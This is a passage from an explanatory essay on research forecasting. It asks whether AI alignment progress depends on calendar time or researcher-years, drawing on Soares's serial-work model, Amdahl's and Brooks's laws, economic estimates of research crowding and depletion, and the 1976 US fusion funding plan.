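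Davidson also listed as a drawback that his preferred definition ignores any benefit from spreading research over time. At typical growth, a field takes about 16 years to double its cumulative effort. If it could hire enough people to do the same work in one year, the method would count the same progress, even if most of those people had to wait for one another's results.

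## The case for calendar time: steps that must follow one another

People who favor measuring in calendar time think the slowest part of a field's development consists of serial steps, meaning work that has to wait for earlier work or that takes a minimum time however many people are available. In their view, extra researchers can do more useful work in the meantime but can't shorten the time a field takes to mature.

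Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute uses a toy model to argue that calendar time matters. He supposes that aligning an AGI takes 1,000 person-years of research. Of these, 900 divide into 180 pieces that each take one person five years, and people can work on all of them at once. The other 100 divide into four pieces that each take 25 consecutive years.

With 184 suitable people, 180 finish after five years and the other four carry on for another 20 years, so the project takes 25. With 10,000 people it still takes 25 years, because the extra people can't speed up the last four. If only total effort mattered, 1,000 people would finish in one year and 10,000 in about five weeks.

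Forty people are enough to finish in 25 years. Four take the long pieces, and the other 36 each do five short ones in a row. Smaller teams fit the fixed-effort model, since doubling the number of people roughly halves the time. Adding people beyond 40 doesn't shorten it further. So λ is about 1 while the field is small and 0 once it is large, and the model supports calendar time only for fields that already have enough people to cover every long piece.

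The model also doesn't justify counting from a field's founding paper. The 25 years start when capable people begin the long pieces, so if nobody starts one of them until year 15, the project finishes in year 40. Soares also expects most of a real workforce to contribute little. He thinks that, with a tenth of the people doing the job correctly half the time, the 900 person-years would more realistically take 1,800 people ten years, a total of 18,000 researcher-years.

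Soares built the model to answer researchers who justify making AI more capable by saying their work helps alignment even more. If AGI is 26 years away, the long pieces can finish with a year to spare. Work that brings AGI two years closer leaves only 24 years, which is too few even if it also completes all 900 person-years of short pieces.

### Amdahl's law

Computer designers face the same problem when they add processors. Amdahl, in *Validity of the single processor approach to achieving large scale computing capabilities* (1967), reported that about 40% of the instructions computers executed were housekeeping, such as organising data, and that this share had hardly changed in ten years. He thought a specialised machine might halve it but couldn't cut it to a third. Housekeeping seemed to be sequential, so he concluded that extra processors could speed up a computer by at most five to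 seven times.

Amdahl gave no formula, but the one that now carries his name follows from his reasoning. If a share s of the work is serial, and N processors divide the rest evenly, then

speed-up = 1 / (s + (1 − s)/N)

If 10% of a program's running time on one processor goes to steps that must follow one another, ten processors run it 5.3 times as fast as one, and a hundred run it 9.2 times as fast. No number of processors can run it ten times as fast, because those steps always take as long as before.

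Soares's model also has a serial share of 10%, yet 40 people finish 40 times as fast as one person would, because his four long pieces can run side by side. Amdahl's law treats all the serial work as a single chain. ACCU's *Refocusing Amdahl's Law*, an article for programmers, describes a bound that fits Soares's model better. This bound is the total work divided by the span, the longest chain of steps that depend on one another. For his model, the bound is 1,000 / 25, or 40. If each long piece had to wait for the one before, the span would be 100 years and the bound would fall to 10.

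| People | Years by pure effort count | Years with four 25-year pieces side by side | Years with the four pieces in a single chain |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 100 | 100 | 190 |
| 40 | 25 | 25 | 123 |
| 184 | 5.4 | 25 | 105 |
| 1,000 | 1 | 25 | 101 |
| 10,000 | 0.1 | 25 | 100 |

The last column follows Amdahl's formula, which assumes that people divide the short pieces only before the chain starts or after it is complete. If they worked on the chain and the short pieces at the same time, every figure in that column from 10 people upwards would be 100. In either case, working out how long a field must take requires knowing how its serial work is arranged, as well as that it makes up a tenth of the total.

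The limit applies to a job of fixed size. Engineers later got much larger speed-ups from a machine with 1,024 processors by giving it bigger problems, in which the serial part was a tiny share of the work. Research fields also tend to take on more questions as they grow. A large field can therefore produce far more results than a small one without reaching a particular goal much sooner.

### Why one step has to wait for another

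Some results depend logically on earlier ones. Fermat's Last Theorem is the statement that no positive whole numbers satisfy aⁿ + bⁿ = cⁿ when n is greater than 2. *Fermat, Taniyama-Shimura-Weil and Andrew Wiles, Part I* (Rognes, 2016) sets out the steps that led to its proof. In 1984 Gerhard Frey showed that a solution would produce an unusual elliptic curve, the graph of a certain kind of cubic equation. In 1986 Kenneth Ribet proved that this curve could not come from a modular form, a type of highly symmetrical function. In 1994 Andrew Wiles proved that every elliptic curve of the relevant kind does come from a modular form, so no solution exists.

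Ribet could not have proved anything about Frey's curve before Frey described it. But Wiles's theorem doesn't rely on Ribet's, and in principle someone could have proved it before Ribet proved his. Before 1986, Wiles had no reason to think that proving it would settle Fermat's problem. In an autobiographical note for the Shaw Prize, he recalls that news of the approach transformed his working life. Part of the wait therefore came from not knowing which theorem mattered, and a larger field with more people trying unpromising ideas might have shortened it.

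Training also takes calendar time, and training more people at once doesn't shorten it for any of them. Wiles could take up the problem in 1986 partly because he had spent two years at Harvard, after his graduate studies, learning about modular forms and modular curves.

Soares makes a bolder claim, that fields sometimes have to wait for a new generation. He argues that researchers often build a field around slightly wrong concepts, and that the people best able to replace them are newcomers who have learned the technical methods but are young enough to see the problem afresh. He finds this pattern in the history of mathematical analysis and quantum physics. If alignment needs three such rounds, five years won't be enough, however many people join. Claims that new fields need 30 or 40 years often rest on a similar story, in which the founders' ideas win over the first young recruits and serious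 criticism takes another 20 or 30 years to develop. But this generational pattern is an interpretation of selected episodes. Wiles's two years suggest that training a person takes much less than a generation.

Researchers may also have to wait for an instrument. In 1543 Copernicus published his case that the Earth goes round the Sun, but nobody saw moons circling Jupiter until Galileo turned a telescope on the planet in 1610. The moons showed that not everything in the sky circles the Earth. Hiring more astronomers in 1550 wouldn't have revealed them, because people can't make them out with the naked eye. The telescope came from spectacle-makers, so astronomers had to wait for progress in another trade. Experiments can also have to be done in order. In fusion, each large machine depended on results from earlier ones.

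Some alignment research needs a capable AI system as its instrument. Researchers can interpret most of the visual patterns that large image-recognition networks learn from photographs, but not those that small networks learn from handwritten digits. Some people therefore argue that better AI lets safety researchers start work they couldn't do before. If they are right, progress in AI leaves less time for safety research but also removes some of the waiting for suitable systems to study.

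Errors can also take time to surface. Wiles announced his proof of Fermat's Last Theorem at a conference in Cambridge in June 1993, as Nautilus' *How Math's Most Famous Proof Nearly Broke* (2015) recounts, but the argument had a flaw, and there was no complete proof until 1994. Astronomers took much longer to correct their belief that the Sun goes round the Earth. *How long would it take to solve the ASI alignment problem?*, a page about artificial superintelligence (ASI) on the website for Soares and Yudkowsky's book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, uses that history to argue that scientists often settle on a wrong theory until observations force them to drop it.

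The page concludes that humanity could probably solve alignment with a hundred years and unlimited retries, but would probably get it wrong even with three hundred years if it could never safely test a much smarter AI. Neither more calendar time nor more researcher-years would help if the decisive evidence arrives only with the disaster. People who expect AI to improve gradually reply that weaker systems will expose many of the mistakes while there is still time to fix them.

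### Why adding people can cause delay

Extra people can also slow a project down, as Brooks (1975) argued in *The Mythical Man-Month* from his experience of managing software. The man-month is the software industry's equivalent of the researcher-year. Brooks accepted that a project's cost depends on people multiplied by months, but denied that its progress does. People and months are interchangeable only when workers can divide a task without needing to talk to one another, as in picking cotton. At the other extreme, extra people can't shorten a task that can't be divided, such as a nine-month pregnancy.

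Software falls between the two, and much of its debugging has to happen in sequence. Each new worker also needs training, which takes up an experienced worker's time. Communication grows faster than the team does. If everyone has to coordinate with everyone else, n people form n(n − 1)/2 pairs, which is 45 pairs for ten people and 4,950 for a hundred.

Brooks gave the example of three people with four months to do 12 man-months of work. The first quarter of the job takes them two months instead of one, leaving nine man-months of work and two months to do it. The manager adds two people, but one experienced worker spends the third month training them, so only two people make progress and seven man-months remain. Five people can't do that much work in the one month left. The team must also divide the job again, lose some finished work and test for longer. Brooks judged that the project would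 finish as late as if nobody had joined, and summed up the danger in what became Brooks's law: "Adding manpower to a late software project makes it later."

Brooks called this an outrageous oversimplification, and his figures don't fully support it. The original three people would finish after five months. If only training took time away from the work, the team of five would finish after about 4.4 months, so the new people would still help. The larger team would finish as late as the original three only if dividing the job again and extra testing took another three man-months, which Brooks didn't show.

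McConnell (1999), in *Brooks’ Law Repealed?*, thought even the month of training was absurdly pessimistic for a project only two months old. He argued that Brooks’ law applies only near the end of a project, and that managers are bad at judging when the end is near. A team that thinks it is three weeks from finishing may have six months to go, which is plenty of time for new people to become useful.

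Unlike members of a single team, most alignment researchers never need to coordinate with most of the others, so counting pairs of researchers greatly overstates how much growth slows the field. Training newcomers is a more serious burden. In a field that grows by 20% a year, at least a sixth of the researchers have been there for less than a year. At 50% growth, it is at least a third, and experienced people have to teach them. But this burden is mostly temporary, and a field with decades of work ahead has time to make up for it.

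### Which alignment work is serial?

Soares thinks alignment includes both parallel and serial work. Observing how current AI systems behave is fairly parallel, because many people can make observations at once. He can also imagine many researchers working out what an AI is thinking, given good enough tools for looking inside it. Work that needs the right concepts for describing minds and goals is more serial. He compares it to Einstein's general relativity and Alexander Grothendieck's rebuilding of algebraic geometry, which he thinks needed someone to spend years rethinking the basic ideas. Much current alignment research falls in between, but Soares expects the conceptual part to be the bottleneck.

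He adds that alignment's leading researchers don't "stack", meaning that four of them don't finish in a quarter of the time, because each tends to pursue a separate approach. If every approach would succeed after 30 years, a hundred researchers would still need 30 years. Soares admits that real approaches would differ in length. If each is equally likely to take any time between 20 and 60 years, one researcher working alone would need 40 years on average. Among three who start together, the first to succeed would need 30 years on average, and among nine, 24. Adding researchers makes it more likely that someone has picked an approach that takes less time, but nobody finishes in less than 20 years.

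One objection to Soares's argument is that his examples come from mathematics and theoretical physics, which may be the most serial work people do. Engineering is often easier to do in parallel, and it has sped up greatly in wartime. The Manhattan Project, for example, pursued several ways of producing bomb material at once and tested a bomb within three years of starting in 1942.

People who share Soares's view answer that alignment isn't yet a well-specified engineering problem. Physicists had discovered fission before the Manhattan Project began, so its engineers knew roughly what they were trying to build. On this view, nobody knows even in principle what aligning a superintelligent AI would involve. Once someone figures that out, a huge number of engineers could help carry it out.

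This answer is convincing only if alignment needs a general theory first. Some critics think practical methods could be good enough to align AI about as capable as people, and that those systems could then help align the next ones. That path might still involve several steps in sequence, but each could be an engineering problem. Researchers also may not know which conceptual work deserves decades of attention until they have seen the results of more parallel work.

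The disagreement is older than Soares's model. Yudkowsky (2013), in *Do Earths with slower economic growth have a better chance at FAI?*, argued that safe AI (FAI, or "friendly AI") needs a long series of insights, while developers could cobble together unsafe AI from many separate pieces. Slower economic growth might therefore help by delaying unsafe AI and leaving more years for the insights. Christiano objected that this argument relied on many claims that were unlikely to all be true. Yudkowsky defended the claim about insights, but gave odds of only between two and four to one in its favor.

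Grace (2013), in *Economic growth and parallelization of work*, thought growth had the opposite effect to the one Yudkowsky described. If the population stays the same and everyone becomes more productive, each researcher does more work in sequence over a lifetime, and fewer have to hand over to someone who starts out ignorant. This also makes calendar comparisons across eras less reliable. A chain of calculations that took a physicist a year in 1900 might take an afternoon now, and AI tools could shorten such steps further. Training and long experiments may not shorten nearly as much, so the calendar time a field took in the past is a better guide when most of it was spent on these.

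### Has anyone measured the serial share?

Soares chose his 10% as an illustration, and nobody seems to have measured the real figure for alignment or any other research field. Amdahl could count a computer's instructions, but no similar record exists of which research steps had to wait for which others.

The closest thing to a measured limit comes from software. In Communications of the ACM, the software engineer Bertrand Meyer describes McConnell's survey of studies and cost models, which agree that adding staff can shorten a project by at most about 25% of the time it would take with the best-value team. A project that would take that team 12 months would therefore still take at least about nine months with extra staff.

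The 25% limit for software assumes a project that already has a sensible number of people. A field with a handful of researchers may be far short of that, so the limit doesn't imply that forty years can shrink only to thirty. The figure also doesn't separate serial steps from time spent on communication and training, so it isn't a serial share in Amdahl's sense.

Trammell, an economist at Epoch AI, writes in *Even after R&D is automated, parallelization constraints could delay a technological singularity* (2026) that how far research can run in parallel has "barely been studied". He points out that standard growth models allow arbitrarily fast progress given enough researchers, which he thinks is implausible. However many engineers join a robot factory, they won't double its productivity in ten minutes, because they have to find improvements, make them and test them, probably several times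 over.

In Trammell's model, a field can use only so much research effort at once, though better tools and organisation raise this ceiling. An accurate simulator of the factory, for example, would let engineers test many changes at the same time. Adding researchers helps a field only until it reaches its ceiling. Trammell believes that fields in the past were usually limited more by a shortage of researchers than by the ceiling. If so, many old fields took decades partly because few people worked on them, and their calendar times would overstate how long a field with more researchers needs. He offers no measurements of the ceiling to support this judgement.

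He does suggest a way to get some. Experimenters could give larger and larger groups of AI agents the same research problem, such as training a small language model more efficiently, and compare how far each group gets in a fixed time. Keeping the time fixed would help separate the effect of crowding from the way a problem gets harder as people use up the easy ideas. The results would show when extra agents start to duplicate one another's work, and whether better coordination tools postpone that point. The test would be less informative about fields where people spend years in training, or where the crucial instrument doesn't exist yet.

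## How much faster a field moves when it has more researchers

Economists have been estimating for decades how much faster research goes when more people do it, a quantity close to the serial share. Adding researchers probably speeds up research, but less than proportionally, and the estimates are too rough to show by how much.

### One scale for both measures

Davidson's algebra for research progress set the crowding exponent, λ, to 1. Erdil, Besiroglu and Ho (2024), in *Estimating Idea Production*, solve the same formula with λ left free. Between two dates t₁ and t₂, the level A that a field has reached rises according to

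(A(t₂)^β − A(t₁)^β) / β = θ ∫ I(t)^λ dt

where the integral runs from t₁ to t₂ and I(t) is the number of researchers at work. The right-hand side is a running total to which each year adds I^λ, so it counts researcher-years when λ is 1 and calendar years when λ is 0. With λ at 0.5, a year with 100 researchers adds 10.

Doubling the number of researchers therefore multiplies the field's speed by 2^λ, which is 2 when λ is 1, about 1.4 when it is 0.5, and about 1.15 when it is 0.2. The depletion exponent, β, does not affect this trade-off between people and years, but it does affect how large the total must become before the field reaches a given level.

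The two fields from the fixed-effort example show what a middling λ does. One had 100 researchers every year and finished in 50 years. The other started with 20 and grew by 21% a year. Suppose the problem is always one that the steady field solves in 50 years. With λ at 0.5, the steady field's total at that point is 50 × √100, or 500. The growing field finishes when

√20 × (1.1^t − 1) / ln 1.1 = 500

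where 1.1 appears because it is the square root of 1.21. The solution is a little under 26 years.

| λ | Years the growing field needs | Researcher-years it uses |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 20.4 | 5,000 |
| 0.75 | 22.5 | 7,500 |
| 0.5 | 25.8 | 14,000 |
| 0.2 | 33.8 | 66,000 |
| 0 | 50 | 1.4 million |

Lowering λ from 1 to 0.5 delays the growing field by only about five years, because it adds people so quickly, but nearly triples the researcher-years it needs. At 0.5, neither calendar years nor researcher-years from one field would accurately predict when the other finishes. The steady field's 50 years would be almost twice as long as the growing field takes, and the growing field would reach the steady field's total of 5,000 researcher-years more than five years before it finished.

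Using a single λ for a whole field is a simplification. In Soares's toy model, λ is about 1 up to forty people and 0 beyond that. In real fields λ may also fall with size, but more gradually, so an estimate from a field of one size may be wrong for a field ten times larger. The formula also leaves out the minimum time that some work takes, however many researchers there are.

### Why each researcher seems to achieve less

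Suppose a field grows from 100 researchers to 1,000 over twenty years, but its yearly progress only doubles. Crowding could explain this, because a thousand people duplicate one another's experiments and compete for the same equipment, and would have done so just as much if they had all started on the first day. The easy discoveries may also have run out, which would have slowed the original hundred too. Or perhaps the original hundred were unusually able and the next nine hundred less so.

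If the field shrank back to 100 people, the crowding would ease immediately. Average ability would also recover if the best people stayed, but the easy discoveries would already have been made.

Confusing crowding with depletion leads to bad forecasts. Someone who blames crowding for a slowdown caused by depletion will conclude that extra researchers are nearly useless, when in fact they help as much as ever and the remaining problem is bigger. Depletion also matters less than it seems when comparing two fields with similar goals, because the older field's total effort already includes the work of getting through its own hard stretch.

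### Are ideas getting harder to find?

In *Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?*, Bloom, Jones and colleagues (2017) present the best-known evidence on depletion. For fields with good records, they divided the yearly percentage improvement by the number of researchers who produced it, and called the result research productivity. They mostly estimated the number of researchers by dividing research spending by a typical graduate's wage. Many growth theories assume that research productivity stays constant, so that a fixed number of researchers can keep a technology improving by the same percentage every year.

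Computer chips are the main example in Bloom and colleagues' 2020 study. The number of transistors on a chip has doubled about every two years since 1971, or roughly 35% growth a year. Research effort rose 18-fold over the same period, so each doubling came to need 18 times as many researchers. The size of the increase depends on whose research is counted. It is 8-fold by the study's most conservative measure and 352-fold when only Intel and AMD are counted, mainly because Intel was tiny in 1971.

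They found similar declines in farming and medicine. They measured output in farming as the percentage growth in crop yields, and in medicine as either the number of new drugs American regulators approve or the years of life saved by falling death rates. Spending on individual diseases was hard to find, so they measured research effort on each disease by counting scientific publications.

| Field | Period | Rise in research effort | Change in output per unit of effort |
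|---|---|---|---|
| Computer chips | 1971–2014 | 18-fold | Fell 18-fold |
| Corn | 1969–2009 | 5.3-fold | Fell 12-fold |
| Soybeans | 1969–2009 | 7.3-fold | Fell 5.8-fold |
| Wheat | 1969–2009 | 2-fold | Fell 3.8-fold |
| Cotton | 1969–2009 | 1.7-fold | Rose by about two thirds |
| New drugs | 1970–2014 | 9-fold | Fell 5-fold |
| All cancers | 1975–2006 | 3.5-fold | Fell 1.2-fold |
| Breast cancer | 1975–2006 | 5.9-fold | Fell 8.2-fold |
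| Heart disease | 1968–2011 | 5.1-fold | Fell 5.3-fold |

The crop figures include research on pests and weeds. If we count only research on seeds, effort on corn rose 23-fold and research productivity fell 52-fold, and productivity fell even for cotton. The medical declines are also steeper if we count only publications about clinical trials.

In cancer research, the years of life saved per publication rose until the mid-1980s and then fell. Bloom and colleagues suggest that ideas in some areas may get easier to find before they get harder. A young field that has just found good methods might therefore get more from each researcher for a while. A forecast that assumes ideas get harder to find from the founding year would miss any such early gain.

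The study can't separate depletion from crowding, because its main calculations assume that λ is 1. When researchers and results both grow at steady rates, the research formula requires

λ × growth rate of researchers = β × growth rate of A

and the data settle only the ratio of λ to β. For chips, research effort grew by about 7% a year and density by 35%, so β is 0.2 if λ is 1. For the whole American economy, the same method gives a β of more than 3. Setting λ to 0.5 would halve both figures and fit the growth rates just as well.

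Bloom and colleagues chose a λ of 1 because they expected crowding to be worst when a field doubles in a single year and milder when it grows gradually, and because they saw no agreement on a better value. They also noted that λ could exceed 1 if researchers in a larger network learn more from one another. Changing λ doesn't alter their finding that output per researcher fell, but it changes how much of the fall is attributed to the problem getting harder and how much to the number of people working on it.

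### What counts as harder

In *Must-Read*, the economist Brad DeLong (2017) found the comparison odd. He was commenting on an early draft that put the increase in researchers for chips at 25-fold. By his count, chip density had doubled 25 times since the early 1970s, making chips about 32 million times as dense. The latest doubling therefore added 32 million times as much density as the first and took 25 times as many researchers. DeLong saw no reason to treat exponential growth as normal and anything less as a decline.

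Each chip researcher was adding more than a million times as much density as in 1970. The research formula gives this result whenever β is below 1. As the field advances, each percentage gain takes more work, but each researcher adds more in absolute terms. So DeLong is right about chips, and chip ideas became harder to find only if an idea is defined as a fixed percentage improvement.

The objection is much weaker for crops. Corn yields have roughly doubled since the 1960s while their percentage growth per researcher fell 12-fold, so each researcher was adding about a sixth as many bushels as before. The objection doesn't apply to medicine, because Bloom and colleagues counted drugs and years of life there instead of percentages. Depletion in the everyday sense does seem real in both fields.

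Davidson's method treats every 1% rise in A as equally likely to bring success. Alignment has no measure comparable to transistors per chip, so nobody can check whether its researchers are making steady percentage gains, steady absolute gains or neither.

The agricultural economists Alston and Pardey (2022), in *Are Ideas Really Getting Harder to Find?*, also object that Bloom and colleagues divide each year's growth by the number of researchers in that same year. Research adds to a stock of knowledge that contributes to growth over many years but also becomes less useful over time. For example, a new wheat variety takes years to reach farmers and loses some of its value when pests adapt to it.

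If results take 20 years to arrive and a field grows at a steady rate, dividing by today's larger workforce understates productivity by the same proportion every year, so the delay alone does not create a false decline. The trend changes only if the workforce has grown faster in some periods than in others. Knowledge that wears out is a more serious problem, because some researchers are then working to maintain current yields, and they look unproductive in a calculation that counts only growth.

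Economists still disagree about how to read the evidence. A more recent paper is titled *Growth Is Getting Harder to Find, Not Ideas*, and a 2025 paper by Ando, Bessen and Wang is titled *The Rising Returns to R&D: Ideas Are Not Getting Harder to Find*.

### Have the researchers changed?

The number of researchers in the United States grew roughly sixfold between 1960 and 2017. Growth that large is hard to achieve without hiring less able people. *Self-Selection and the Diminishing Returns of Research* (Ekerdt and Wu, 2024) estimates that the average ability of American researchers fell by 49% over those years. If so, the sixfold rise in headcount was only about a threefold rise in total research ability.

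Ekerdt and Wu inferred researchers' ability from their pay, because nobody has tested every researcher since 1960. They found that people who left research for other jobs had been earning less than the researchers who stayed. In their model, this means that people on the borderline between research and other work are weaker researchers than average, and an expansion of research draws in more people like them. Pay also became more unequal among researchers and other graduates, as one would expect if colleges had begun admitting people with a wider range of abilities.

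Most of the estimated fall comes from the growth of college education. Researchers rose from 0.6% to 1.4% of the labour force, but they made up a smaller share of graduates, which by itself would have raised the average slightly. The 49% figure depends heavily on the model, since pay can become more unequal for reasons unrelated to ability.

In a July 2026 appendix to the paper, Ekerdt and Wu added more direct evidence. They compared two groups of Americans who took the same aptitude test, one surveyed from 1979 and the other from 1997. Scientists and engineers in the later group had lower and more varied scores, while other workers showed no such change. They also found that inventors who got their first patent in the 2010s received about 42% fewer citations than those who started in the 1980s, after adjusting for year, technology and number of co-authors. They caution that the later inventors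 may have been less experienced rather than less able, and that they can't fully separate the two with their data.

Bloom and colleagues divided spending by the average wage to adjust for researchers' ability, since less able researchers earn less and would count for less. But Ekerdt and Wu point out that the average wage falls along with average ability, so dividing by it cancels the adjustment and gives something close to a headcount.

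Ekerdt and Wu get a β of about 1.8 for the American economy when they use only the number of researchers, and about 1 when they also correct for researchers' ability. Much of what looked like depletion would then be a one-off effect of expansion, which stops growing once research stops taking a larger share of the workforce. Crowding, by contrast, depends on the number of researchers, so it would keep getting worse as the population grew, even if researchers' average ability stayed the same.

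This effect probably doesn't apply well to a small field. A country can expand research only by recruiting more of its population, while a small field can recruit from larger fields. The average talent of its researchers could even rise if the field becomes more prestigious and attracts people who would once have gone into physics. But if only a few people have the right talent for the field's central problem and they joined early, the average will fall long before the field is large, and researcher-years will overstate what later recruits add.

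### Estimates of crowding

Economists call crowding the "stepping on toes" effect, and many have tried to estimate it by comparing how research inputs and new knowledge vary across countries, industries or years. *Stepping on toes in the production of knowledge* (Sequeira and Neves, 2020) combined these estimates in a meta-analysis and found an average λ of around 0.2. This is close to the calendar end of the scale, since ten times as many researchers would make a field only about 1.6 times as fast.

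The estimates vary a lot around the average. They tended to be higher in studies that measured research effort by labour, and in those that used instrumental variables, a technique for isolating changes in effort with an outside cause. They were lower in studies that covered only rich countries. Sequeira and Neves also found some evidence of publication bias, meaning that the published estimates may not be a fair sample of all the estimates researchers obtained. Most of this literature concerns the knowledge output of whole economies or industries, so a λ of 0.2 for a country's research is weak evidence about a field of a few hundred people, where many important questions may have nobody working on them.

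Erdil and colleagues estimated λ and β together for particular cases. For the American economy, they used total factor productivity, the part of economic output that the amounts of labour and capital don't explain. For the software fields, they measured how much less computing or data a program needed to get the same result.

| What improved | What counted as effort | Best estimate of λ | 90% range |
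|---|---|---|---|
| US productivity | Researchers, from spending and wages | 1.33 | 0 to 2.7 |
| Stockfish, a chess program | Tests of proposed changes | 0.39 | 0.26 to 0.52 |
| Computer vision | Authors of papers | 1.41 | 0.29 to 6.0 |
| Reinforcement learning | Authors of papers | 1.48 | 0.27 to 6.7 |
| Solvers for logic problems | Authors of papers | 2.14 | 0.39 to 11 |
| Linear programming | Authors of papers | 1.26 | 0.22 to 5.8 |

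The ranges for productivity and Stockfish follow from the standard errors. The estimates in the last four rows mostly reflect a broad starting assumption about λ, centred on 1 and running from about 0.08 to 12.7. Erdil and colleagues had only one overall rate of improvement for each of those fields with which to update that assumption.

Stockfish, an open-source chess engine, is the only case with a tight estimate. Its developers test proposed changes on a shared network that records how many tests are run each day. That number rose and fell over the years, so Erdil and colleagues could check whether the program improved faster when more tests were run. It did, and a model in which the amount of testing had no effect on the rate of progress (λ = 0) fitted significantly worse. Doubling the number of tests seems to make progress about 31% faster.

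That result may not apply to the number of researchers, because computers run the tests. Doubling the number of people might double the number of good ideas, even if doubling the number of tests doesn't double the number of improvements found. Contributors may also run more tests when they see promising ideas, which could explain part of the link between testing and progress.

Dividing the growth rate of outputs by the growth rate of inputs can give a misleading estimate of the ratio of λ to β. For Stockfish, testing grew by 23% a year and the program's efficiency by 55%, which gives a ratio of 2.4, but the full estimate was about 0.8. The simple division works when inputs and outputs have both grown steadily for a long time, which is rarely true of a young field.

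### Why researcher numbers may seem not to matter

Erdil and colleagues could not rule out a λ of 0 for American productivity, using Bloom and colleagues' own figures for 1948 to 2014 (p = 0.13). If the number of researchers had no effect on productivity, data that seemed to show an effect this strong would still turn up about one time in eight. Erdil and colleagues report that in many fields, no available measure of effort predicts progress significantly better than a model that ignores effort.

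The estimate was 1.33, which would mean that a field's speed rises more than proportionally with its number of researchers. The range around the estimate is wide enough to include both no effect and a more than proportional effect, so the result doesn't show that calendar time is the better measure.

The data are little help in estimating λ and β because the number of researchers and productivity both grew too smoothly, by about 5.15% and 1.41% a year. If λ is 1 and β is about 3.65, the growing difficulty of research exactly cancels the growth in the workforce, and productivity rises by 1.41% every year. If λ and β are both 0, productivity rises at the same rate, but the extra researchers have no effect. Distinguishing these cases requires years in which the workforce grew unusually fast or slowly, and there were hardly any. Erdil and colleagues calculate that the 67 years of data are worth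 about three independent observations for this purpose.

Counting the wrong thing as effort also pushes λ towards 0. In one of their examples, a change in the law leads companies to file many more patents for the same research. An analyst who uses patents to measure effort will see effort jump while progress stays the same, and conclude that effort barely matters. Leaving out people in neighbouring fields, or including people who do something else, causes a similar error. So does comparing this year's effort with this year's progress when results take a decade to appear.

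The same errors could be lowering the average of 0.2 in the meta-analysis. Estimates were higher in studies that used instrumental variables, which fits this explanation because instrumental variables can correct for some kinds of mismeasurement.

Bad data leave the true λ uncertain, but they don't show that it is high. There are some good reasons to believe that more researchers speed up a field, but they have to come from elsewhere. If λ were exactly 0 at every size, one researcher would get as much done as a million, which nobody believes. For most fields, λ could plausibly be anywhere from about 0.2 to 1, and the evidence does not favour any value in that range.

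### How much λ matters for alignment

The fivefold range for λ makes a large difference to forecasts. Suppose alignment began in 2001 and has grown by 20% a year since, and that this growth will continue. Suppose also that the field had done 10% of the necessary work by early 2026, which is the gut feeling given in *How Hard a Problem is Alignment?* The table shows how the forecast changes with λ. The last column is a separate calculation that applies a base rate of 30 years from some older field to a field with ten times as many researchers at every age.

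| λ | Share done after five more years | Further years until finished | A 30-year base rate becomes |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 25% | 13 | 3 years |
| 0.75 | 20% | 17 | 5 years |
| 0.5 | 16% | 24 | 9 years |
| 0.2 | 13% | 51 | 19 years |
| 0 | 12% | 225 | 30 years |

Lowering λ from 1 to 0.5 lengthened the growing field's time by only a quarter in the two-field example, but here it nearly doubles the remaining time. Alignment took 25 years to get to 10%, and in the forecast a growing workforce gets through the other 90% much faster. The less the extra people help, the closer the remaining time gets to nine times those 25 years, or 225 years.

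The longer waits in the table assume that the workforce keeps growing by 20% a year. At that rate, it would be about 80 times as large after 24 years and about 11,000 times as large after 51 years. Growth would have to slow well before then, so even if the table's other assumptions hold, the field would finish later than the table shows.

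## Whether money can buy time: the 1976 United States fusion plan

Estimates of λ are so imprecise partly because nobody runs the same research programme twice with different budgets. In 1976, the American government's fusion planners projected when they would reach the same goal under five levels of funding.

In fusion, which powers the Sun, two light atomic nuclei collide hard enough to overcome their electrical repulsion, join and release energy. On Earth this takes a gas at around 100 million degrees Celsius, called a plasma, which cools if it touches the walls of its container. The leading method in 1976 was to hold the plasma with magnetic fields inside a doughnut-shaped machine called a tokamak. A demonstration reactor is the last stage before commercial power stations. It produces electricity safely and reliably enough for power companies to decide whether they want one. In this section,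 a fusion programme is mature when it has a working demonstration reactor.

### Five budgets for one reactor

The U.S. Energy Research and Development Administration's *Fusion Power by Magnetic Confinement Program Plan* (1976) calls its five funding levels "Logics". Under Logic I, the program funds research at an arbitrary level to build basic understanding. Under Logic II, the budget grows, but new projects wait until there is money for them. Under Logic III, the program starts projects as soon as the science justifies them, and under Logic IV, as soon as someone sees the need. Under Logic V, it grants every reasonable request immediately and rushes construction.

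| Logic | Reactor starts operating | Total cost from 1978 | Average per year |
|---|---|---|---|
| I | Perhaps never | No total given | – |
| II | About 2005 | $16.2 billion | $580 million |
| III | 1998 | $15.5 billion | $740 million |
| IV | About 1993 | $14.8 billion | $920 million |
| V | About 1990 | $20.1 billion | $1,550 million |

The costs are in constant 1978 dollars. The yearly budgets for Logics II and IV add up exactly to these totals, and those for Logic III come within 1%. The dates are less exact than they look. For example, the planners wrote only that a reactor might operate in the early 21st century under Logic II, and 2005 is the last year in its budget table.

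Moving from Logic II to Logic IV brings the reactor forward by 12 years and makes it 9% cheaper. Logic V brings it forward another three years but costs 36% more.

These figures imply values for λ, if average spending stands in for the number of researchers. Logic II spends $580 million a year for 28 years and Logic IV $923 million a year for 16, so

λ ≈ ln(28/16) / ln(923/580) ≈ 1.2

The same calculation from Logic IV to Logic V gives about 0.4. So the planners expected extra money to speed up fusion at least proportionally until the budget reached about $900 million a year, and much less after that.

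The budget tables suggest that λ is above 1 here because the slower schedule, Logic II, pays for more years of salaries, and not because researchers get more done when more of them work at once, as a λ above 1 would normally mean. Building the machines costs $5.1 billion in Logic II and $5.7 billion in Logic IV, and the tokamaks cost exactly the same in both. Running the programme, including its equipment, costs $11.1 billion in Logic II and $9.1 billion in Logic IV. Laboratories have to pay their staff while they wait for the next machine, and Logic II lasts 12 years longer.

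The total is nearly constant because the planners listed much the same machines for Logics II to IV, at much the same prices, and changed how soon the government would pay for them. The plan is therefore evidence of what well-informed people believed about fusion, but it can't confirm that they were right, so it supports an effort measure less strongly than the constant total suggests. A later official estimate also varied little with the schedule. In 1979 the Department of Energy told a House committee that a demonstration plant would cost $12.1 billion if it opened in 1995 and $11.9 billion if it opened in 2000, in 1981 dollars.

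In Logic V, almost all the extra money goes into construction, which nearly doubles to $10.8 billion. More than half of the increase is for alternatives to the tokamak. Part of the money spent to save those last three years therefore goes to building several designs at once instead of waiting to learn which works best.

### Machines that wait for one another

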